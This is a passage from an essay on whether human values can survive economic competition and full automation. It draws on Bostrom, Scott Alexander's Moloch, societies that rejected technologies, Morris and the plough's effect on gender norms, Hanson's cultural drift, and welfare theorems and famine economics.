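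In that world, people would have far less time to correct a mistake. If the slower society's annual growth is 1 percentage point lower, it takes about forty years to fall from half of the total to 40%. If the gap is 20 points, it takes two years, less than most parliamentary terms. American courts and legislatures needed decades to adapt the law to factory accidents. A society could withstand such a delay at the old pace, but at the new one it would be tiny beside its rivals before the first reform passed.

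The calculation applies only to values that slow growth year after year. Many values instead reduce output by a fixed proportion. A country that shuts everything for one day a week might produce a seventh less than its neighbour, but if both grow equally fast afterwards, its share of their combined output falls from 50% to 46% and stays there. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, and nobody expects Germany's economy to disappear because of it. Full automation may change this. If machines build more machines, a country that forgoes output this year has fewer machines next year, so a fixed reduction in output turns into slower growth.

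### Competition that nobody enjoys winning

The slower society in the first row still gets richer every year if its growth stays positive, even as its share shrinks. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a process that could leave nobody to enjoy the wealth. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he imagined minds that run as software and can copy themselves in moments, so the time children take to grow up would no longer limit how fast evolution happens.

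In one of Bostrom's scenarios, these minds keep handing parts of their thinking to specialised programs that do the job better. Eventually nothing conscious may remain, though the economy keeps running. In another, the minds stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. Bostrom listed humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting among the things that make life worthwhile. He suggested that some of them spread because, like a peacock's tail, they showed off health and intelligence by taking a lot of time and energy. If minds could prove their quality with less effort, perhaps by letting others inspect them, displays such as dancing would waste resources.

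The growth formula gives a sense of the speed. If two equally numerous kinds of mind could each double every month, but one spent time on music and so copied itself a tenth more slowly, the musicians would fall from half the population to 27% in a little over fourteen months.

Bostrom was describing a possibility that depends on strong assumptions, namely that music is useless for work and that resources go to whoever multiplies fastest. His remedy was a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government. It would change incentives so that minds with a life outside work could compete. This remedy is drastic because a bad singleton would have no rivals to correct it.

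Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collects more familiar traps of this kind. The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which the ancient god Moloch stands for everything that crushes people in modern civilisation. Alexander argues that a system can persist even if everybody in it hates it, without anyone working to keep it going, because each person may be doing the sensible thing given what the others do.

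His clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month. If everybody installs one, everybody earns $700. Then one farmer switches his off. He makes $999 and the others make $699, so they start switching theirs off too. Once four hundred farmers have switched off their filters, each of them earns $600, less than when everyone filtered. Yet any of them who switched the filter back on would lose another $299.

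*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* models such traps as a process of selection. The share of cooperators falls to zero unless everyone cooperates at the start, and even then a single defector can end the cooperation. This makes Alexander's argument similar to Dafoe's, but the two differ on who benefits. A country that industrialises early may become happier as well as stronger, so competition can spread a technology that people later welcome. In Alexander's lake example, competition makes everyone poorer, and they all know it. The lake is also easier to fix, because a government can fine anyone without a filter, whereas no government has authority over the great powers.

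Alexander saw four things that hold such competition back. There are sometimes resources to spare, cruelty is sometimes unprofitable because badly treated workers produce less, competitors may be competing to give people what they want, and people can coordinate. He expected the first three to weaken as technology improves, leaving coordination as the only lasting defence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that the world mostly doesn't look like this. Kingdoms don't reliably expand until they collapse, and most countries spend only a moderate share of their income on their armies. The United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Mowshowitz thinks pessimists imagine perfect competition everywhere, with many sellers of identical goods, free entry and complete information. Most firms and countries have some resources beyond what they need to compete,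 and people use them for things they care about.

Real fishermen also do better than Alexander's. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishermen had fought over the best spots. In the 1970s they began to draw lots for their starting places and move along one place each day. They could see from their boats if anyone cheated. Mowshowitz's evidence and Ostrom's are convincing about the present, but Mowshowitz concedes that muddling through won't be enough against an artificial general intelligence or another very powerful optimiser. AI might also remove the slack he relies on, if software agents can compare every price and copy every rival's methods overnight.

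### When slower societies survive

A country that falls behind can survive unless a bigger rival is able to exploit its weakness. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained independent thanks to treaties, American protection and the rarity of annexation. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much larger enemy. Nobody knows whether AI will weaken this protection by letting a richer state disable another's defences, or strengthen it by making defence cheaper than attack.

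Slower societies can also close the gap by copying, although the growth formula treats it as permanent. A country can let others make the expensive mistakes and later adopt what works, as Japan and South Korea did while growing rapidly for decades. But a society that closes the wealth gap this way also adopts some of the practices it had wanted to avoid.

Rivals may agree on limits, as the leading naval powers did at Washington in 1922 when they capped their battleships. That agreement slowed an expensive race for over a decade, until Japan pulled out at the end of 1936. Battleships suited a treaty because they take years to build and are hard to hide. An AI company can hold back briefly on its own, but a long pause requires its competitors to pause too.

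Sometimes a society can compete without giving up a value, because the value strengthens its economy. A law that moves children out of factories and into schools deprives a mill owner of cheap labour this year but gives the country literate workers ten years later. A rival country that kept its children in factories would be making a mistake. Alexander later moved towards this view. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he argued that the fittest animals evolve somewhere between total competition and none. An eye takes several mutations to evolve, and if the early ones only waste energy, harsh competition eliminates them before the eye is complete. Research laboratories that must meet every quarterly target have a similar problem.

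Much of this protection depends on people doing the work. If machines do the inventing, sending children to school may still be good, but it no longer helps a country compete.

### Technologies that people turned down

Barnett and colleagues say that no society will forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They would be wrong if some society had refused such a technology while its rivals used it, without suffering for it.

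**Firearms in Japan.** Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades its warlords were using them in huge numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, then tightly controlled gunmaking. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the account that Japan returned to the sword for the sake of samurai culture. Dafoe follows this account and says the shogunate paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the country forgot how to make them.

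Historians of Japan seriously doubt that the country gave up guns because it valued swords. David Howell showed in 2009 that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Lords still kept gunners, and schools still taught marksmanship. Japan did stop improving its guns and making them in large numbers, but it also had hardly any wars after the 1630s. A government that has defeated all its rivals has good reasons to keep weapons scarce, regardless of how much it values swords.

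The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships in July 1853 and demanded trade. He returned with more ships in February 1854, and Japan signed a treaty that March. By 1868 reformers had overthrown the shogunate, and they soon abolished the samurai as a class. Some Japanese had seen the danger before Perry. Takashima Shūhan, an official from Nagasaki, demonstrated Western gunnery to the shogunate in 1841, while Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War.

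If the doubters are right, Japan had little use for guns until foreigners came. That fits Dafoe's mechanism better than the romantic story that Japan sacrificed a useful weapon for its values. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan had so much time only because it was an island, and would have had far less freedom on the steppes of Asia. A country that bans powerful AI today has no such protection. The shogunate also controlled everyone nearby who might have started an arms race. Similar control over AI would require an agreement among the states able to build such systems. Japan did catch up well enough to defeat Russia in 1905, but the countries it was chasing grew by only one or two per cent a year.

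In Old Order Amish churches in North America, each congregation decides which devices its members may use. A congregation usually has a few dozen families, who confirm or revise their rules twice a year, often after seeing what happened when someone tried a device. They mainly ask how a device would affect family and community. Churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes around 1910 because people gossiped on them instead of visiting, but later accepted shared telephones in small sheds outside. Most of these churches forbid members to own cars but let them ride in other people's.

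The Amish grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024 because they have large families and most of their children join the church. They are growing faster than the rest of the country. But competition still affects them. In the late 1960s, dairies began to insist on refrigerated bulk tanks for milk. The Lancaster churches accepted tanks cooled by diesel engines instead of mains electricity, but refused to let the dairies collect milk on Sundays.

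The Amish are the best evidence that ordinary people can judge technology by their own values and mostly stick to their decisions. But they do so inside a country whose army defends them, whose customers buy their furniture, and whose Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A community could refuse AI in the same way and do well, as long as outsiders kept the peace and respected its land. The Amish also need time to watch a device in use before they judge it, and an AI system that changes every few months would be a different product by their next meeting.

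**Human cloning.** Researchers in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 after 277 attempts, and many countries responded by banning the cloning of people. In 2005, a divided United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration. Scientists in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but no one has shown that a cloned human exists.

Values clearly helped keep scientists from cloning humans, but so did the danger, since most cloned animal embryos die and some of the survivors are ill. Barnett and colleagues are right that the case is little evidence against their rule. A government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait twenty-five years to find out whether the clone had any interest in physics, while AI benefits investors and generals much sooner. Still, cloning shows that scientists can refrain from a practice for three decades without a world government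 when it would bring them disgrace and little profit.

**Civil nuclear power.** Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but in November 1978 its citizens voted by 50.5% to 49.5% never to switch it on. Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The United States is a less clear case of a society refusing nuclear power. Utilities there later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, mostly because of rising costs and weak demand, and orders dried up before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Older reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

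Austria's rejection of nuclear power shows that voters can turn down a working technology after paying for it. The decision cost Austrians little because they had rivers and mountains for hydropower and could buy gas and coal. Austria is now somewhat richer per person than France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, so competition hasn't made the two countries converge on nuclear power in nearly fifty years. But if AI could do every job more cheaply than people, a society that rejected it would have no such substitute, because human labour would cost more. AI's demand for electricity has also begun to undo earlier decisions about nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019, so that its owner could restart it and help to power data centres.

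Nuclear weapons are a harder test than power stations because they do offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden dropped a serious weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. So the rule is too strong if it means that every society able to get such a technology will take it. Most countries that went without had a powerful ally or faced no enemy that made a bomb seem necessary, and inspectors could check that their neighbours weren't building one. The great powers that protected their allies kept their own bombs. A similar bargain over AI could spare most countries from racing, but it would leave decisions about the technology to the few that kept it.

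## How values change to fit the way people produce

Amish congregations can judge a telephone by its effect on family life because they still want much the same family life as their grandparents did. In most societies, values change more between generations. If people gradually come to approve of whatever helps them prosper, their values will seldom hinder material progress, and the people who remember wanting something else will eventually die.

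### Energy, equality and violence

In 1982 Ian Morris, now a historian at Stanford, was working on a dig in a Greek village when an old man rode past on a donkey. His wife walked beside him, bent under a bulging sack. One of the students asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris tries to explain both the man's answer and why he himself was startled by it.

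Morris argues that people have had three broad systems of values over the past twenty thousand years, and that how they got their energy explains which one they held. Foragers, who live off wild plants and animals, tend to value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers prefer hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People who burn coal, oil and gas favour most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. These changes do not show steady moral improvement. Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of violence falls throughout, but tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then declines.

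Values change through a kind of selection, in which groups whose values suit their way of producing outcompete the others. A foraging band moves often and owns little, so a man who tries to give orders has no means to enforce them, and the others can leave. Farmers store grain, dig canals and leave fields to their children. Villages that accept a chief can organise this work, and men who care about inheritance watch their wives closely. Factories need workers who can move and learn, and customers with money, so a country that keeps women or serfs from becoming either loses talent and sales. This selection works much like competition in Dafoe's account, but here competition changes what people want as well as what they do.

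Morris concludes that the values people now hold dearest will probably stop being useful fairly soon, and that people will then drop them. He doesn't think all values change, though. Nearly everyone in his three kinds of society cares about fairness, love, loyalty and preventing harm, but they disagree about what these require. The old man in the village might have agreed that a husband should treat his wife fairly and still seen nothing unfair about the sack.

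Four critics replied in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford pointed to ancient Athens, a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves as equals. He also saw ideology in Morris's idea that each age gets the thought it needs. It matters whose needs those are, because the values that keep an estate running suit the owner better than the slaves. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, thought that measuring values on this scale misses what life was like for the people who held them. The novelist Margaret Atwood asked what would become of modern values if the energy system collapsed.

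The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected by distinguishing the values people hold from those they ought to hold. She argued that nobody can sincerely hold a value while regarding it as just an aid to prosperity. Someone who thinks slavery is wrong, for example, doesn't mean that it suits only economies with little coal. Morris replied that he could find no values other than those people actually hold.

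Athens fits Morris's theory better than it seems to, because it kept slaves and gave women no vote. The fishing peoples of the Pacific north-west fit less well. They lived off wild salmon but had nobles and slaves, so wealth that people can store may matter more than whether they farm. The theory is also hard to test, because industry spread from one corner of Europe and the dozens of industrial countries are therefore not independent trials.

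### What the plough did to women's work

A single technology that some farmers used and others didn't makes a better test. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested the plough. Hoe farming needs many workers, and women can do it with children nearby. Ploughing takes strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it, and it is dangerous to small children. Boserup thought that men therefore took over the field work in ploughing societies, and that people there came to believe a woman's natural place was the home.

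In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested whether that belief lasted after people stopped ploughing. They used the Ethnographic Atlas, a database describing how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialization. Of the 1,156 groups with information on ploughs, 159 had ploughs. The researchers matched the groups to 7,612 modern languages and a map of where people live to estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors ploughed.

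They then compared countries, allowing for differences in income, climate and early political development. The share of women who were in the labour force in 2000 averaged 51% across countries, and was about 12 percentage points lower where everyone descended from plough users than where nobody did. Fewer women also owned firms or sat in parliament in countries where more people descended from plough users.

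This is an average tendency, and other forces can easily outweigh it. Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, gives plough scores of 0.34 for the Philippines and 0.87 for Vietnam. At 12 points per unit, that difference of 0.53 predicts that the share of women who work will be about six points lower in Vietnam, but it is in fact far higher. Across all countries, ancestral ploughing accounts for 6% of the variation in women's employment.

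Perhaps societies that already kept women at home were more willing to take up the plough. Alesina and colleagues addressed this possibility by using crop suitability to predict ploughing. Ploughs help more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet, and soil and climate determine which of these crops will grow, whatever people think about women. With this method, the estimated gap grew to about 22 points. But ancestral land suited to sorghum and millet is associated with nearly 19 points more women at work today, even though it is a weak predictor of whether people there ploughed. Something else about that land probably affects women's work, so the larger estimate deserves less trust than the smaller one.

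The most interesting evidence comes from the children of immigrants, who live under the same laws and in the same job market but inherit different beliefs. Among daughters of immigrants to the United States, those whose parents came from countries that used the plough were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those whose parents came from countries that did not. For married women the gap was 9 to 14 points. In Europe, immigrants' children whose families came from plough-using countries were 7 to 9 points more likely to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Alesina and colleagues infer that beliefs passed down in families account for 35% to 50% of the plough's effect, and that things like laws and markets account for the rest. These percentages are rough because emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave.

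Later work mostly supports the basic finding. Baiardi and Naghi (2024), in *The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles*, applied machine-learning methods to the question and found a larger effect. Vu found that ancestral ploughing makes no significant difference to men's employment, which is what we would expect if ploughing works through beliefs about women. The gap also remained after he corrected for similarities between neighbouring countries, a common source of false results in this kind of history.

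Vu also suggests that plough norms were passed down less faithfully where the climate had been unstable, presumably because old customs were a poor guide to new conditions. This would matter a great deal for AI because it implies that rapid change weakens tradition. But it is the shakiest part of his paper. The effect was too imprecise to be statistically significant when he added it to the original study of migrants' children. It also relies on earlier research, and *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication of that research, found major mismatches between the published description and the computer code.

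### Richer countries change, but from different starting points

The example of the plough and gender covers only one technology and one value. Since the 1980s, interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people in dozens of countries the same questions about a much wider range of values, including religion, authority, family and trust. The answers differ enormously between countries. Around 2000, 3.6% of Icelanders agreed that men should have first claim on scarce jobs, compared with 99.6% of Egyptians.

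*Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000) uses three rounds of the World Values Survey, covering 65 societies and three-quarters of the world's population. As countries grew richer, their people tended to move away from absolute rules and towards tolerance, trust and taking part in public life. But the values of historically Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox and Confucian countries remained different even at similar levels of wealth. These differences seem to depend more on nationality than on personal religion, since German Catholics answered more like German Protestants than like Catholics elsewhere. In *Value Change and the Persistence of Cultural Traditions*, Inglehart and Welzel (2012) conclude that development changes values and that traditions also last.

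Countries' values can change in the same direction while the differences between them last for a long time. The United States, for instance, has been unusually religious for a rich country throughout the survey's history. The change can also reverse. When incomes collapsed in much of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, people there became less trusting and more concerned with getting by. Modern tolerance may therefore depend on people continuing to feel secure, which growth alone doesn't guarantee.

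Inglehart thought that people form their basic values when young and mostly keep them, so a society's values would change over decades as one generation replaces another. Behaviour can change faster. Alesina and colleagues note that the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970, in a country settled largely by descendants of plough users. An inherited norm can last for centuries under little pressure, then give way within a working life once jobs, wages and contraception push against it.

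Individuals sometimes don't adapt their values to the economy at all. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of Francis of Assisi, who gave away everything he had in an age when the rich did as they liked. This is harder for whole societies, though the differences between equally rich countries suggest that a given level of technology allows quite different ways of life. Nobody has observed how values respond to an economy that doesn't need people's work. If industrial societies came to favour equality partly because they needed willing and educated workers, as Morris's theory implies, full automation would remove one of their reasons for favouring it.

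### Values that nothing tests

Morris assumes that values which don't work will disappear. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is no longer true and has spent much of the past few years warning about what he calls cultural drift. He borrows the term from biology, where genes drift if they change without natural selection sorting the useful changes from the harmful ones.

*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* sets out the reasoning Hanson gave in a 2024 talk. Much of what evolution achieves comes from competition between species, and Hanson thinks the same holds for cultures. A few centuries ago the world had thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed the ones with bad customs. Now there are far fewer cultures, their elites copy one another, and hardly any die out. Norms are also changing faster than ever, and Hanson argues in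 *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that reason does not drive most of this change.

Robin Hanson compared cultures to companies on The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024). Many firms develop bad habits, but there are millions of firms, and when one fails its customers go elsewhere. If the world had only three firms, a bad habit could spread through all of them before anyone saw the damage.

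Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. South Korea's fertility rate in 2024 was 0.75 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady. If that rate lasted, every hundred people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren. In *Directed Culture Trials*, a post from October 2026, Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

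One objection is that "drift" is the wrong word, because random change would not go in the same direction everywhere. Birth rates have fallen in places as different as Iran, Italy and South Korea, and economists have ordinary explanations, including contraception, women's wages and pensions that replace children as support in old age. Hanson can accept this, because his argument depends only on the change going uncorrected, but he still has to show that it will. Governments are trying to raise birth rates, so far with little success. Selection also continues, and if other groups keep shrinking, the descendants of the Amish and of ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have large families, will make up a larger share of the world's population.

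A deeper problem is that Hanson judges a culture by whether it lasts, which is a poor measure of goodness, since farming societies kept slaves for thousands of years. He reasonably replies that people who care about their values should want somebody to hold them in two hundred years. That makes survival a requirement, but it doesn't show that a culture which survives more easily is better.

Beliefs that suited plough farming have outlasted it by generations, which gives Hanson some support. The World Values Survey fits Morris better, because values there follow wealth fairly regularly. AI could make Hanson's problem worse. A shrinking population eventually runs short of workers and inventors, so people would at least notice from falling growth that something was wrong. An automated economy could keep growing while the society that owned it shrank, so people would not get that warning.

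### If people come to approve, have they lost anything?

Suppose adult children in some country feel obliged to look after their frail parents. Then machines become available that can safely lift, wash, feed and talk to an old person at any hour. By 2060 nearly everybody thinks a machine is the considerate choice, and a daughter who insists on caring for her parents herself seems a little odd. A survey that year would find that the economy serves people's values well, even though those values changed after the machines arrived.

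Judged by today's values, the change looks like a loss, because children have stopped doing something they owed their parents. This standard lets people object to a change before it has altered them. But it also lets every generation veto the next one's values, and the old man on the donkey could have used it to oppose married women's right to own property. Today's values also conflict in this case. Many people want their parents to have company, but many parents would hate to have a son wash them. People judging by today's values might approve of a machine that washes their parents but object to their parents eating dinner alone.

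The people of 2060 would judge care by machines a success. Their view should count, since they know what living with the machines is like and people today can only guess. But later values will approve of almost any change that goes deep enough, including one caused by a drug that made everybody content. The people of 2060 may also have experienced only one of the two kinds of care they are comparing. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are those who have experienced both. By that test, the best judges here are the generation in between, who nursed their own parents and were later looked after by machines.

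It seems more promising to ask how people came to approve. In the 1980s, Jon Elster used Aesop's fable of the fox, who decides that the grapes are sour after failing to reach them, to describe people who stop wanting what they can't have. In one possible version of the country, old people try the machines, many like not being a burden, and families who prefer to provide the care themselves can still take paid leave. In another, employers abolish the leave, builders stop making homes with a spare room, and a manufacturer spends heavily on telling people that family care is selfish. People in both versions could give identical answers to a survey in 2060, but only the second version gives us strong reason to think that they have lost something and persuaded themselves not to mind.

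Around 1850, roughly 70% of Americans over 65 lived with their children, and by 2000 fewer than 15% did. The economist Dora Costa found that Union Army veterans with larger pensions were more likely to live apart from their families, which suggests that old people had long wanted independence and could now afford it. The historian Steven Ruggles put more weight on the young, who left when wage work replaced the family farm. Both explanations can be partly right, in which case the change was a choice for some people and a loss for others.

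If Morris is right, modern beliefs in equality came from economic pressure too, so discrediting values because they came from pressure would also discredit those beliefs. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, offers another way to judge values. She considers a theory that morality exists because it helped the species to survive. Such a theory might explain perfectly why people feel bound by morality and still give nobody a reason to make a terrible sacrifice for it. So the origin of a value doesn't settle whether to keep it. On her view, people need to be able to know exactly where their values came from and still think it makes sense to act on them.

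Some values in Morris's story pass that test more easily than others. A woman who learns that equality spread because factories needed workers can still give excellent reasons for wanting it. The woman with the sack would have found it harder to endorse her position after learning that it came from the strength needed to handle a plough. Applying the test to machine care would require telling people which alternatives disappeared and who profited from the change. The old would have to be asked as well as the children whose time the machines saved, and some would surely still approve.

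People could better compare family care with machine care if family care remained practical long enough for many of them to try both. Paid leave and spare rooms cost money, however, and a country that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. The comparison also takes years. If machines took over most care of the old within five years, the habit of family care would be gone before many people had long experience of both.

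## What market prices count and what they leave out

A daughter who wants to nurse her father herself, instead of leaving him to a machine, can express that value in a market only by paying for it, perhaps by giving up wages or renting a bigger flat. Many economists see this as a strength of markets, because people who pay for what they want give strangers a reason to supply it. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from tradesmen's regard for their own interests, not from "the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker".

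Adam Smith's butcher doesn't need to like his customers as long as he wants their money. Smith added that only a beggar chooses to depend mainly on the benevolence of others. A beggar has nothing the butcher wants, so the butcher has no self-interested reason to serve him. Smith's account of why markets serve people therefore contains the indifference claim, that markets respond to purchasing power and not to human welfare as such.

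### What the first welfare theorem promises

In the 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave Smith's idea a mathematical form, now known as the first welfare theorem. It concerns competitive equilibrium, in which everyone has bought the best they can afford and supply matches demand at the going prices. The standard statement, given in Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), is that if markets are complete and people always want a little more of something, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement would make one person better off without making somebody else worse off.

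The proof is short for an economy with a fixed stock of goods. Suppose another way of sharing out the goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new share must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everybody else's new share must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought something better with the money left over. So the new shares together cost more than the old ones. But this is impossible, because both sets of shares contain the same goods at the same prices.

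The theorem strictly assumes that everything affecting people's welfare has a price or a settled owner, and that nobody is big enough to move prices. It also assumes that nobody harms or helps others without paying or being paid for it, and that people have clear preferences that the market doesn't shape. No real economy meets all these conditions, so the theorem is most useful as a list of things that can go wrong.

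Even a perfect market guarantees very little about how people live. If one man owns everything and values even the last bit of his food, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because feeding anyone else would make him slightly worse off.

### Votes in proportion to wealth

A competitive market in effect gives some people's welfare more weight than others'. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, or how well off they are. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra dollar would add to their utility. An extra dollar usually adds least for the rich, so they usually get the largest weights.

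The weights are easiest to see with logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Suppose two people share 100 units of a good, and the first gets x₁ and the second x₂. The market acts as if it maximised

a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = 100.

One more unit adds a₁/x₁ to this sum if it goes to the first person and a₂/x₂ if it goes to the second. At the maximum these two gains must be equal, so the weights a₁ and a₂ are in the same proportion as the amounts the two people get. If one can afford 90 units and the other 10, the richer person's welfare counts nine times as much. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call this "one dollar one vote".

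The result depends on the shape of the utility function. If the value of an extra coin falls with the square of consumption, which is faster than logarithmic utility implies, someone nine times richer counts 81 times as much. Some economists reject these comparisons because they think nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that people's ability to notice differences provides a rough unit. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice another dollar. They admit that this unit has odd results, such as giving the better bottle of wine to the connoisseur who can taste the difference.

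Nobody in a market adds up these weights. Negishi used them to prove that an equilibrium exists, and Argenziano and Gilboa stress that trade starts from existing inequality but doesn't create it. Still, the weights are used in policy. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) describes how some economic models of climate change use them, partly because the weights rule out transfers from rich regions to poor ones. With logarithmic utility, losing $1 hurts someone who lives on $1,000 a year as much as losing $50 hurts someone who lives on $50,000. A model with these weights treats a dollar lost by either person as equally bad. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that even if large transfers between countries will never happen, a good government should give everyone's welfare equal weight when it compares policies.

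Suppose a worker earns 40 coins a week minding machines for a firm that turns grain into fuel for those machines. Farmers bring 100 units of grain to market each week and sell them for one coin each. The worker buys 40 units to eat and the firm buys 60. Then the firm's owner installs an AI system to mind the machines. He no longer pays the wage, so he has 100 coins to spend on grain, and he buys all 100 units.

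| | Worker's grain | Firm's grain | Price | Worker's weight | Owner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 60 | 1 coin | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After | 0 | 100 | 1 coin | 0 | 1 |

Both outcomes are Pareto efficient as long as the owner has a use for the last sack, because giving the worker any grain leaves the owner with less fuel. The farmers sell the whole harvest at the same price in both cases, so they couldn't learn from their accounts that a customer is starving. With equal weights, the best split would be 50 units each.

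The example is extreme because the worker has no savings, relatives, vote or other job. But grain does have rival uses. More than a third of the American maize crop already goes into ethanol, mostly for people's cars.

### Hunger in Bengal and in theory

The famine that struck Bengal, then a province of British India, in 1943 killed between two and three million people in that year and the years that followed. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that lack of food was not the main cause. He estimated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine.

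Sen thought many people had lost their "entitlement" to food, meaning their ability to grow it, buy it or claim it from the state. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and the price of rice there nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943. The wages of farm labourers rose far less. Fishermen and barbers could also get much less rice for their fish and haircuts than before. The government and large employers supplied cheap grain to workers in Calcutta they considered essential to the war.

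Sen's figures came from official crop estimates, which were unreliable. Peter Bowbrick, an agricultural economist, accused him in 1986 of misusing them and argued that the shortage was severe. The historian Mark Tauger later used records from rice research stations to argue that a fungus had destroyed much of the crop harvested at the end of 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda, a historian of famines, also concluded that there was a real shortfall, but that the authorities could have covered it if they had not put the war first.

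The Bengal famine is therefore doubtful evidence that people can starve when food is plentiful. It is better evidence that purchasing power largely decides who goes hungry, since a bad harvest doesn't explain why labourers died while people with secure salaries ate. Defenders of markets can fairly add that Indian provinces had restricted grain exports to one another, which kept out some of the rice that Bengal's high prices would have attracted.

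Even a perfect market would not necessarily have prevented such deaths. Coles and Hammond (1993) point out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* that standard theory avoids the question by assuming that everyone could survive without trading, which hardly anyone outside a self-sufficient farm could do. They dropped the assumption and found that, with some technical adjustments, an equilibrium still exists and is still Pareto efficient, even though some of the people in the model die.

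A village that fits their model shows how this happens. It has 100 people and 120 acres. An acre feeds one person for a year, and one person can farm two acres. Fifty villagers own 2.4 acres each and the other fifty own nothing. The owners farm 100 acres themselves, and the remaining 20 acres need only ten workers. The fifty landless villagers compete for those ten jobs, which drives the wage down to just enough food to stay alive. Ten of them survive and forty starve, although the village grows enough food for 120 people. Each landowner eats 2.2 times what a person needs.

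No monopoly, tax or swindle caused these deaths. Coles and Hammond show that everyone would survive if the land were divided equally or if rent were taxed. A five-sixths tax on rent, with an equal payment to every villager, would let each of them buy enough food to live on. The wage would fall to zero because there would be more workers than the land could use, but nobody would need a wage to survive. Barnett and colleagues expect people to live in much the same way after full automation.

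Subsidising the price of food doesn't save anyone in the model. Sellers' prices rise by the amount of the subsidy, and the taxes that fund it take away the gain. This result depends on the assumption that farming always uses land and labour in fixed proportions, so it is weak evidence about real food subsidies. The model also covers a single period and leaves out how a famine unfolds.

The villagers in that example also care only about their own food. If each landowner would instead give up a tenth of a ration to save one starving neighbour, nobody would do it alone, because feeding the neighbour takes a whole ration. But the fifty owners together value saving the neighbour at five rations, so a tax of one-fiftieth of a ration each would leave them all better off by their own standards. If one person owned all the land and cared no more than each of the fifty does, he would let the neighbour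 starve. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends taxation for such shared aims, and spreading power widely.

Once people care about each other in this way, the starvation outcome is no longer Pareto efficient, because the tax would benefit everyone. The theorem fails in this case because the owners have no market where they can jointly buy what they want.

### Things that nobody can sell

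Prices handle other communal goods badly for much the same reason. Someone who returns a lost wallet makes a town slightly more trusting but can't send a bill to the strangers who benefit. Someone who cheats a customer uses up a little of the trust that everyone relies on, and pays only the customer back, if that. Markets do sell substitutes for trust, such as locks, cameras and lawyers, so a town that becomes less trusting may spend more. (Whether trade itself wears trust away is a separate question, which economists have tested in experiments.)

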